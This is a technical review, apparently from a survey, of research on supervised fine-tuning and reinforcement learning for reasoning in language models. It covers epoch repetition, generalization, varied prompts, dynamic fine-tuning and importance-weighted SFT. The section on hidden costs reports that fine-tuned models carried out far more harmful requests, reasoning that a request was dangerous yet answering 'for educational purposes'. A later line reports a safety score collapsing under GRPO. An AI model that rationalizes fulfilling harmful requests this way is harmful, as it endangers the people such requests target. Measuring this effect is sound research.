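In these tests, a model got no credit for an answer if it was still reasoning when it reached the 30,000-token limit. Olmo finished 24% of its answers after one epoch of training and 89% after 32. For GPQA, Kopiczko and colleagues also report accuracy among the finished answers alone.

| Epochs | Examples | Finished (%) | Correct among finished (%) | Correct overall (%) |
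|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8 | 43.0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6 | 40.6 | 40.0 |

Overall accuracy is the product of the two columns before it. It tripled because the model finished three times as many answers, while accuracy among finished answers fell slightly. The model may still have improved a little, since the questions it could finish after one epoch were probably the easier ones. The extra answers weren't guesses, since between 1 and 16 epochs the model finished 537 more answers and got 212 more right, or 39%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. There is no such breakdown for AIME. Much of the benefit of RL on a single problem also came from teaching the model to finish, so the two most striking results on tiny datasets may have a common cause.

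It is less obvious why training on 51,200 complete traces doesn't teach a model to stop. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which found that accuracy rose from the first epoch to the fifth and then levelled off, suggests exposure bias as an explanation. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the teacher's text. When it answers a question, it predicts from its own text, including any mistakes, and may reach a state unlike any training example.

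Repetition makes a model more confident, which could reduce unrecoverable slips when it samples its answers. This would matter most for long answers. If a model makes such a slip on one token in 10,000, it would get through a 170-token answer 98% of the time, but a 5,000-token reasoning trace only 61% of the time. Halving the slip rate would raise the success rate on the long trace to 78%, but would add less than one point on the short answer. Nobody has measured these slips in this setting, and Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition advantage as an open problem.

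The choice of learning rate doesn't explain the advantage of repetition. The team picked each model's rate by benchmark accuracy after one epoch on 51,200 examples, which should favour the single-pass runs. If anything, this understated the benefit of heavy repetition, particularly for Qwen3-4B, whose rate was 1.5 times that of the other two models.

The model also doesn't seem to need correct examples. Kopiczko and colleagues sorted the Qwen3-8B traces by whether the final answer was right and trained Olmo on each group. After 16 epochs on 400 traces, the wrong ones gave 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the right ones. Wrong traces tend to come from harder problems, which may make up for their mistakes. The small lead for wrong traces is probably noise, because an unsorted set of 400 gave a lower average than either group,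 and a mixture should score close to both. Yu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning.

These results suggest that SFT on a few hundred traces mainly brings out ability the base model already has. Sheikh tested a procedure the model lacked, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7, which the base model got right only 0.2% of the time. Training on a set of worked solutions, with each seen about eight times, raised accuracy to 37.9%. Training for the same number of updates on a larger set, with each solution seen once, raised it to 66.3%. This is a single synthetic task, but variety clearly beat repetition on it, whereas the two had ended level on competition mathematics, which the model could already do.

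### Other skills get worse before they get better

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a correct trace written by Qwen3-32B. They tracked its performance on subjects outside the training data. One epoch took 80 updates. The scores below are percentages averaged over three runs.

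| Test | Before training | Update 20 | End of epoch 1 | End of epoch 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |

Stopping early would have made SFT on mathematics appear to damage everything else. Ren and colleagues call the pattern "dip-and-recovery" and think it accounts for some reports that SFT doesn't generalize. Part of the dip again comes from responses that don't finish. On IFEval, the average response grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at update 20, close to the limit of 32,768, and shrank back to 3,800 by the end of training. The model seems to learn to reason at length before it learns to do so productively.

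The dip at update 20 comes a quarter of the way through the first epoch, before the model has seen any example twice, so repetition can't have caused it. Most scores had recovered by the end of that epoch. The large gains, such as 17 points on GPQA, came in the later epochs.

Recovery can also be incomplete. The IFEval score of Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and had recovered to only 42.3% after eight epochs, although its mathematics and programming scores ended well above where they began.

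### Eight passes over an eighth of the data

Those later gains might come from repeated examples or simply from more updates. To find out, Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 updates, with 32 examples per update. One run used about 2,500 examples eight times each, and the other used about 20,000 once each. Training on the repeated set scored higher on AIME 2024 (61.7% to 48.0%), GPQA (59.9% to 46.8%) and programming (51.7% to 45.4%). It scored lower only on HaluEval, a test of recognizing false statements, by 2.6 points. The result agrees with that of Kopiczko and colleagues on a larger model with a different dataset and batch size.

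A third run made eight passes over all 20,000 examples and did better still on nearly every test, with 66.0% on AIME 2024. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that varied data helps. However, this run also used batches eight times as large, so it processed eight times as much text, which could explain some of the improvement.

They then trained for 16 epochs under increasingly aggressive schedules to see when overfitting would appear. The table shows the final scores in percent, each from a single run.

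| Schedule | AIME 2024 | Programming | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 8 epochs, decaying rate | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| 16 epochs, decaying rate | 68.7 | 58.0 | 63.3 | 65.6 |
| 16 epochs, constant rate | 64.7 | 54.7 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| 16 epochs, constant rate, twice as high | 37.0 | 30.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 |

Training for sixteen epochs did little harm when the learning rate decayed. A constant rate lowered instruction-following scores by several points, and doubling that constant rate damaged every skill, including mathematics. In the doubled-rate run, AIME and programming scores peaked at around epoch 4. No run combined the doubled rate with decay, so the results don't separate the effect of a high rate from the effect of keeping it high.

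Memorization may not fully explain the failed run, because some of its scores swung sharply. On GPQA, the model scored 42.3% at epoch 12, with answers averaging 23,700 tokens, and 57.2% at epoch 14, with answers averaging 10,100 tokens. A model that had simply memorized its training data would be unlikely to regain 15 points after two more epochs on the same data. Unstable training and unfinished answers seem at least as important. The programming score, however, stayed low at epoch 14 even though the answers were short again.

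### Good traces and capable models

Training for eight epochs can help or harm, depending on the target text. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The first paired problems with exploratory reasoning and final write-ups, and the second removed the exploratory reasoning. The third paired the same problems with human-written solutions, many of which were short and skipped steps. The fourth contained long traces for Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

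| Training targets | AIME 2024 | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Long Countdown traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

Short, clear targets written by a model did no damage and produced the best instruction following. The human-written solutions nearly halved the programming score and did not improve mathematics. Someone who tested only the third dataset could easily have blamed SFT for a problem with the data. Countdown teaches almost no mathematics, yet its traces nearly tripled the AIME score, presumably because they show how to try something, check it and go back. However, *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that generalization improved when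 the most frequently branching traces were removed, because models trained on them got stuck in redundant lines of thought.

Small models gained much less from the long traces. After eight epochs, GPQA accuracy had risen from 41.8% to 63.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.5% to 48.5% for Qwen3-8B, but had fallen from 14.3% to 9.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. The 1.7B model's GPQA answers still averaged 28,200 tokens at the end. In one example, it found the right candidates early, then checked the same three numbers dozens of times until it ran out of space. Parameter count isn't a perfect guide, since InternLM2.5 has 20 billion parameters but started weaker than Qwen3-14B and gained less from most of the datasets.

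### Why other tasks overfit after two epochs

O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss on business tasks was lowest by about two epochs. Much of the apparent conflict with these results comes from the choice of measure. Validation loss also rose with repetition in the study by Kopiczko and colleagues, and the judged task scores of O'Neill and colleagues held steady or rose through eight epochs. Both teams compared a small set seen often with a large one seen less. O'Neill and colleagues got lower validation loss with the large set, while Kopiczko and colleagues got higher accuracy with the small one.

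The tasks also left different amounts of room for improvement. A model that already writes complete customer-support answers has little to gain from learning to finish, whereas Olmo after one epoch failed to finish three quarters of its reasoning traces. Length probably contributes, since a longer trace has more chances to go wrong, but it can't be the only factor, because the targets in one of the business tasks averaged 3,000 tokens.

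The starting model matters most for general abilities. O'Neill and colleagues began with models that could already follow instructions, and that ability declined. Ren and colleagues began with base models. Their Qwen3-8B scored only 54.8% on IFEval before training and 56.6% after, so it had less instruction-following ability to lose. Kopiczko and colleagues also began with base models and found some forgetting on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but many epochs on 200 examples caused less forgetting than one epoch on an equivalent number of new examples.

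The studies agree on learning-rate schedules. Keeping the rate constant hurt instruction following both in the stress test and in the single run that O'Neill and colleagues tried. Batch size is a less convincing explanation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT often begins to overfit between the second and fourth epochs, and suggests that many updates from small batches lead to rapid memorization. But Kopiczko and colleagues used a batch size of one, and accuracy still rose for 8 to 16 epochs. Their models memorized the data, but for a long while this didn't make them worse at solving new problems.

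### Costs that reasoning scores don't show

Training on long reasoning traces made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 300 harmful requests before and after training it on mathematics. The share of requests it fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, but only to 23.3% when it was trained on the same solutions without the reasoning. The trained model often generated reasoning that described a request as dangerous but justified answering it for educational purposes, and then gave the answer. The experiment links the decline in safety to the reasoning in the traces, but doesn't isolate the effect of repeating them. The share averaged 44.8% across all checkpoints, so much of the increase probably came well before the last epoch.

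Repeating the same solutions can make a model's reasoning fragile in later training, as Sheikh found with the model trained repeatedly on 579 solutions. A control model that saw the same problems equally often, but with a new solution each time, lost nothing when it then trained on unrelated instructions. The fragility therefore came from the repeated wording rather than the small number of problems. In a harsher test, models that had seen each solution once or three times lost about one point, a model with five passes lost 9.5, and one with nearly eight lost 36. The ability remained, since five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap to the model that had seen each solution once.

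Repetition can also leave a model less able to benefit from RL, as Kang and colleagues found. *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model for wireless communication problems, was noticeably less accurate when RL started from the last SFT checkpoint than from an earlier one. Its developers think the model's outputs had become too uniform for RL to explore. Yu and colleagues cite two other studies in which early checkpoints made better starting points.

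### No test of repetition with both methods

Neither Kopiczko and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues included RL in their repetition experiments. Their results show that SFT can tolerate far more reuse than is commonly claimed, but not whether SFT or RL would tolerate more passes over the same examples. Olmo's score held steady through 128 SFT passes over 400 traces, while Tan and colleagues saw RL overfit at 100 passes over its problems. The models, tasks and training signals in those two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

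Ren and colleagues ran GRPO separately on the full set of mathematics problems, with the same base model and number of updates as SFT. GRPO reached 19.7% on AIME 2024 with one version of the reward and 17.0% with another, compared with 66.0% for SFT. They caution against treating this as a general ranking of the two methods, because GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward and the two used different amounts of computation. SFT also learned from 20,480 worked solutions from a stronger model.

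## Does supervised fine-tuning fail on changed tasks because of the method or the data?

In the experiments that test both explanations, most of the failure comes from the data. A model fine-tuned with the same instruction in every example tends to ignore the instruction, and varying it during training largely fixes this without RL. The cause is less clear when test problems are harder than the training problems, because the SFT runs that handled them were trained on reasoning written by an RL-trained model.

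### A card game and a walk through New York

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In General Points, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets and chooses a move at each point. Training uses compass directions such as "north", and the test uses relative ones such as "left". The prompt always states the current rule, so the model could adapt by following it.

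Both tasks come in a text version and an image version. In the image version, the team also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. For the card task, they trained the model on black suits and tested it on red ones, and for the navigation task, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes around the world.

Both branches started from the same checkpoint, trained with some SFT. One continued with SFT on expert answers, and the other switched to RL with PPO. Both used the same amount of computation. The model could try again after an error message, with up to five attempts per hand of cards. The table gives percentage scores on the changed tasks.

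| Changed test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation by text, relative directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation by images, relative directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation by images, other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

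As training computation grew, RL's scores on the changed tasks rose and SFT's fell, but the size of the effect varied a lot. In text navigation, SFT lost nearly all of the ability the model had at the start. On the cards with new values, RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points and still failed about 85% of hands. The last row is based on 18 routes, so SFT's decline there is a single route, while RL went from 3 completed routes to 14.

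RL also has to generate its answers before training on them. By the team's own formula, this makes a token of RL training on the card game take about three times as much computation as a token of SFT. With equal computation after the shared start, the SFT branch therefore trained on roughly three times as much text, which gave it more opportunity to drift.

RL needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the original Llama model, every run failed because the model answered card puzzles with long, rambling programs, and the grader could not extract anything to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem. RL did not restore the lost ability when it started from a navigation checkpoint that chose the right move less than 1% of the time under the new rule.

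Chu and colleagues tested whether the data caused the failure by running SFT on card-game transcripts that included mistakes and error messages. These transcripts are more varied than expert answers and closer to what RL trains on. Scores under the new rule still fell, and the team concluded that memorization comes from the nature of SFT. But the transcripts varied the attempts while keeping the instruction the same, and later work suggests that varying the instruction is what matters.

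The paper's sample prompt for the new card values sets the jack, queen and king to 11, 12 and 13, but a later line about the output format still counts them as 10. If the real prompts contained that line, it probably lowered both methods' scores on this test.

### Still playing by the old rules

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the SFT half of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 examples from General Points and replaced navigation with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. A search program solved small Sokoban puzzles, and each position in its solutions was paired with the right move to make 3,981 training examples. They trained for 15 epochs.

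For the changed Sokoban tests, the team only renamed the moves and gave the new names in the prompt (for example, 1 for up and 2 for down). The puzzles were no harder. As training went on, accuracy under the new names rose briefly and then collapsed to almost zero, while accuracy under the old names stayed high. Llama's accuracy followed the same pattern in the card game, but Qwen kept about 25% accuracy with the new card values.

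Lin and colleagues first checked whether the failing models' answers, correct or not, were legal under the new instruction. Most were legal early in training, but few were later. The models had therefore stopped following the instruction, but they hadn't necessarily forgotten how to play.

They then built a "fake environment", in which the prompt gives the new rule but the grader still scores by the old one. For example, if the prompt tells the model to answer 1 for up, the grader accepts only "up". A model should pass this test only if it ignores the new rule. On Sokoban, Qwen scored 93% in the fake environment and 98% in the normal one, and Llama scored 90% and 92%. On the card task, Llama scored 68% and 71%. The models were still solving the version they had trained on, almost as well as in the normal environment.

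The explanation fits three of the four combinations of model and task. The exception is Qwen on the card task, which scored only 1% in the fake environment, so its failures under the new values must have another cause.

SFT can produce this behaviour because, when every training prompt contains the same sentence about the rules, the loss is equally low whether or not the model uses that sentence. Nothing in training then preserves the habit of reading it. Chu and colleagues also ran RL on one fixed rule, so the reward didn't depend on reading the sentence either. RL probably keeps the habit because it changes the model less. Lin and colleagues found some support for this when they added a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's average score under the three sets of renamed moves rose from 0% to 59%, but its score on ordinary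 Sokoban fell from 92% to 77%.

### Varied instructions and written reasoning

A more direct remedy is to change the instruction during training. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words to stand for the four moves and stated their meanings in the prompt, so the model had to read the prompt to answer correctly. For the cards, they trained on several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9. In another version, they added a chain of thought before each answer. They compared all of these with GRPO, which started from a model trained for ten steps with SFT on the chain-of-thought data.

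The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. "Renamed moves" is the average over three sets of names, and "harder puzzles" is the average over puzzles with a larger grid, puzzles with a second box, and puzzles with both.

| Training | Sokoban, same rules | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles | Cards, same rules | Face cards count 7 | Face cards count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
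| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 39 | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, bare answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, CoT | 100 | 58 | 46 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, CoT, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 57 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| GRPO | 90 | 67 | 27 | 93 | 87 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts raised accuracy under renamed moves from zero to 88% but slightly lowered performance on the original game. Llama's accuracy under renamed moves rose by the same amount. In the fake environment, scores fell to zero. With varied prompts, the score on harder puzzles fell slightly.

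Varied prompts also barely helped on Chu and colleagues' original card test, which counts the face cards as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy went from 6% to 7%. This test changes the arithmetic as well as the card values, because training never involves numbers above 10. A model can read the new values correctly but have no practice finding equations with them. With the chain-of-thought data, the model could work out the equation, and accuracy rose to 86%. The original card result was therefore partly a failure to follow instructions and partly a failure of arithmetic, which need separate remedies.

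SFT with both varied prompts and CoT matched or beat GRPO on every test in the table. For Llama, it did so on every test except five-card hands, where it scored 23% and GRPO scored 37%.

These comparisons did not test GRPO at its best. On Sokoban, it earned full reward only for the move the search program chose, even if another move would also have solved the puzzle. This is close to imitation and gives up one of RL's usual advantages. Llama reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after GRPO, so that run clearly went wrong. The study also reports no RL run with varied prompts, so the fairest comparison is between GRPO and SFT on CoT with fixed prompts, where neither method is consistently better. GRPO did better than SFT on renamed moves with Qwen and worse with Llama, while SFT did better on most of the card tests.

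Lin and colleagues report each method's best checkpoint, chosen by its average score on these same tests, so their table doesn't show how long either method stays stable. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) takes a similar view of the problem for models that read images, and proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

### Who wrote the reasoning?

The chain-of-thought demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same task. The team sampled 16 answers to each problem from this model and kept the correct ones. SFT may therefore have succeeded on harder problems by copying what RL had already found. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on an RL-trained model's skill, including its ability to generalize, but leaves open whether SFT would have done as well without RL first.

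The reply doesn't affect the result on changed instructions. In that experiment, the bare answers came from a search program and the varied prompts from a list of random words. SFT on this data still scored 88% when the moves were renamed, compared with 67% for GRPO.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the source and amount of SFT data. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with a large set of mathematics problems, then ran SFT on the same base model with answers to the same problems. One set of answers came from the finished RL model and another from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. They tested the resulting models on mathematics and twelve other reasoning benchmarks.

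With one correct answer per problem, both kinds of SFT roughly matched RL on mathematics but did worse on the other benchmarks, where RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. The RL model's answers were better training data than the stronger model's, and a mix with 70% from the RL model worked better than either alone.

Some of RL's lead on the other benchmarks may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the SFT model trained on the stronger model's answers 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the SFT model's answers must usually have been in a format the grader could not parse.

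One answer per problem also gives SFT much less data than RL gets. GRPO had sampled eight answers to each problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT sets to match. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other benchmarks. It matched RL when trained on as many answers as RL had sampled in total, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 were wrong. SFT beat RL when a set of this size took 90% of its answers from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

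The team attributes much of the gain from training on more answers per problem to rare solution methods. A language model labelled the methods in the training answers, and larger sets contained more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger sets also used these methods more often on new kinds of problem, and solved more questions with them. This fits the idea that RL's advantage comes partly from training on many solutions to each problem, which an SFT dataset can also include. But most answers in the best of these datasets came from a model trained with RL, so the results can't be used to estimate what SFT could do alone.

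### An early peak during SFT

Chu and colleagues compared RL with the end of a long SFT run. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B on the card game and tested them at intervals during training, with the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Llama's accuracy on this OOD test peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end of SFT, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Qwen's went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%. RL restored three quarters of the accuracy Llama had lost, but took neither model above its early SFT peak.

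The test has only 234 hands, of which Llama solved 41, then 21, then 36. Qwen's decline and recovery involve a difference of only six hands, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

The paper is an unfinished draft, but an overlapping team followed it with a fuller study, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. It places the peak at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 for Llama and 120 of 800 for Qwen. Ordinary monitoring would have missed the peak, because loss and accuracy on new hands under the training rule kept improving long after it. By the usual definition, the model wasn't overfitting. Loss on the changed rule was also misleading, because it began to rise around checkpoint 50 while accuracy on that rule climbed until checkpoint 140.

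The later study also started RL from many different SFT checkpoints. With Qwen and GRPO, RL improved OOD accuracy by 1 to 6 points from every checkpoint tested between 400 and 1,100, and lowered it from every earlier or later one. The best score after RL was 19.67%, the same as the best score before it. Jin and colleagues attribute these limits to the balance of rewards. In similar runs with Llama and PPO, RL helped when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule, which gave it both successes and failures to learn from.

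The same team checked the pattern outside games by running SFT on a public set of reasoning traces and then RL on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over six OOD benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT, and RL raised it to 54.6. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell from 46.4 to 42.0 and then rose to 43.6. Both models scored highest before SFT, so SFT brought no early gain here, and RL recovered only part of the loss. Ren and colleagues saw other skills dip first and recover later when they trained on long traces, so an early peak isn't a general rule of SFT.

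RL alone can harm a model. When Jin and colleagues ran GRPO directly on Qwen2.5-7B for 400 steps, contest mathematics scores held steady or improved, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 33.9% to 15.2% and a safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5. Hou and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B without SFT, and their average score on other benchmarks rose by ten points. The two teams used different tests and probably different prompts and settings, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. But both used the same base model and RL method, which is a reason not to treat generalization as a fixed property of RL.

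### From thousands of examples to a few hundred

The datasets in these experiments are much larger than a few hundred examples, but some are less varied than their size suggests. Ignoring suits and order, four playing cards can form only 1,820 different hands, and not all of them can make 24. The 10,000 examples used by Lin and colleagues therefore contain each hand more than five times on average, and training repeats the set for 15 epochs. Jin and colleagues used up to 100,000 examples, apparently in a single pass, which would show the model each hand more than 50 times on average. Unless the teams held some hands back, the tests under the training rule mostly used hands that the model had already seen in training, so high scores there don't prove that it had learned to solve new ones.

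The problem of the fixed instruction should carry over to small datasets. A set of 200 examples written for one purpose usually has one prompt template, and a model can learn to ignore a template from 200 examples as well as from 4,000. The collapse might take more epochs to appear because each epoch has fewer updates, but nobody has measured this. At any dataset size, a short program can remedy the problem by renaming the labels or rewording the rules in each example. The problem matters only if users will change the instruction later. A classifier that always runs with the same prompt may do no harm by ignoring it.

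The evidence on reasoning and on the number of answers is harder to apply to small datasets. Sampling 16 answers to each of a hundred problems would give up to 1,600 demonstrations, but only if some model can already solve the problems. If the only way to get such a model is RL on the same hundred problems, SFT on its answers will pass on any overfitting from that run along with the skill. Hou and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem but did not test sets of only a few hundred problems. Their RL run produced eight answers to each of about 17,000 problems, which implies roughly one pass over the data, so it can't show how either method performs when the same problems are repeated many times.

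## Can supervised fine-tuning be made more stable, alone or combined with reinforcement learning?

Several changes to SFT improve accuracy or reduce forgetting, but most were tested on large datasets for a few epochs, so the results offer little evidence about repeating the same data many times. The best evidence on repetition comes from on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the student's own answers token by token. A model trained this way on a single prompt for 1,000 steps kept its gains. Each of these methods uses some feature of RL, so its results also help show how much that feature matters.

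### The hidden reward in supervised fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update as an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{m(y)}{p_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right].$$

Here $p_\theta(y)$ is short for $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $m(y)$ is 1 when $y$ is the target $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because the model samples the target with probability $p_\theta(y^*)$, and dividing by that probability cancels it. The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 divided by the answer's probability if the answer matches the target word for word, and 0 otherwise. A target with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, while one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100.

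Wu and colleagues argue that this weighting produces excessively large gradients and makes SFT generalize poorly. They overstate the point about large gradients. The weight of 100 applies only to the one sample in a hundred that matches the target, so the average gradient on the target's logit still has magnitude $1-p$. This is 0.99 for the unlikely target and 0.5 for the likely one, a ratio of about two. The factor of 50 describes how SFT differs from RL with an ordinary reward of 1, where the average gradient would have magnitude $p(1-p)$ and the unlikely target would have little effect.

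Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each target token by the token's current probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big) \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The table shows the resulting push on the target token's logit.

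| Probability of the target token | Push in SFT | Push in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT almost ignores tokens to which the model assigns very low probability, but it treats tokens with probability close to 1 much as SFT does. After training with DFT, the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". Learning less of this incidental wording could slow memorization.

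DFT still pushes the model towards certainty. If a context has only one recorded continuation, both losses are lowest when the model gives it a probability of 1. DFT can also make the model overconfident where SFT would not. Suppose token A follows a context 70% of the time and B follows 30% of the time. With enough data, SFT settles on those frequencies, but the average DFT push on A's logit is $0.4\,p_A p_B$, which stays positive until the model always chooses A.

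The derivation also treats a whole answer as one choice, while DFT corrects each token separately. If a solution has 300 tokens and each has probability 0.9, the whole text has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so weighting by that number leaves almost no training signal. Wu and colleagues tried weighting whole answers, which follows the derivation more closely, and average accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 15.9% before training and 31.6% with token-level weights. RL would fail for the same reason if it rewarded only an exact copy of one long text, because the model would almost never produce that text.

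### Gains in mathematics, losses on facts

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with written solutions, apparently in a single pass. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
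| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

DFT outperformed SFT at all four learning rates the team tried on the smallest Qwen model, so a poorly chosen learning rate doesn't explain SFT's weak results. DFT also outperformed SFT with LoRA.

Part of the gain may come from making the model more decisive. The team sampled answers at temperature 1, which draws tokens at the model's own probabilities, so a model that concentrates on its favourite answer scores higher even if its ranking of answers doesn't change. A second experiment makes this explanation more plausible. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 140,000 of its own correct answers. SFT reached 24.0%, GRPO 32.0% and DFT 35.4%. A model's own samples contain few tokens that surprise it, so removing the extra weight on surprising tokens can't easily account for an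 11-point lead over SFT. But on such samples, the average DFT update at the start of training is

$$\sum_v p_v \nabla p_v = \tfrac{1}{2} \nabla \sum_v p_v^2,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The sum of squares grows as the probabilities become more concentrated, so DFT sharpens the model even before the selection of correct answers has any effect.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results that also fit this explanation. The study trained three instruction-tuned models on long mathematics traces and sampled 4 to 16 answers per problem. Compared with the untrained models, SFT raised the share of problems solved at least once in all three cases, while DFT lowered it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share was 59.7% before training, 62.5% after SFT and 53.7% after DFT. DFT's single-attempt accuracy was also below SFT's on the two larger models. A difference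 in dataset doesn't fully explain the reversal, since Wu and colleagues used traces from the same collection and found DFT nine points ahead on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their starting model had no instruction training, so it may have had more to gain from concentrating probability on fewer answers.

DFT is a poor choice for teaching new facts because it gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and those are the tokens that carry an unknown fact. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. This is a trade-off for small datasets, because DFT can't distinguish an arbitrary phrase from an essential new fact when both are unlikely.

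### Importance weights and clipped updates

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar method by a different argument. Suppose some source $\mu$ wrote the answers and someone kept only the good ones, giving each a reward $R$ of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward of the model in training is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

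The inequality follows from $u \ge 1 + \ln u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. The right-hand side of the original inequality is the SFT objective, so SFT raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The two sides of $u \ge 1 + \ln u$ are equal at $u = 1$, but at $u = 10$ the right side is only 3.3, so the bound becomes less useful as the model moves away from the source of the data.

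Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying each example's loss by $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model. This gives more weight to examples that the model has become more likely to generate. Clipping keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

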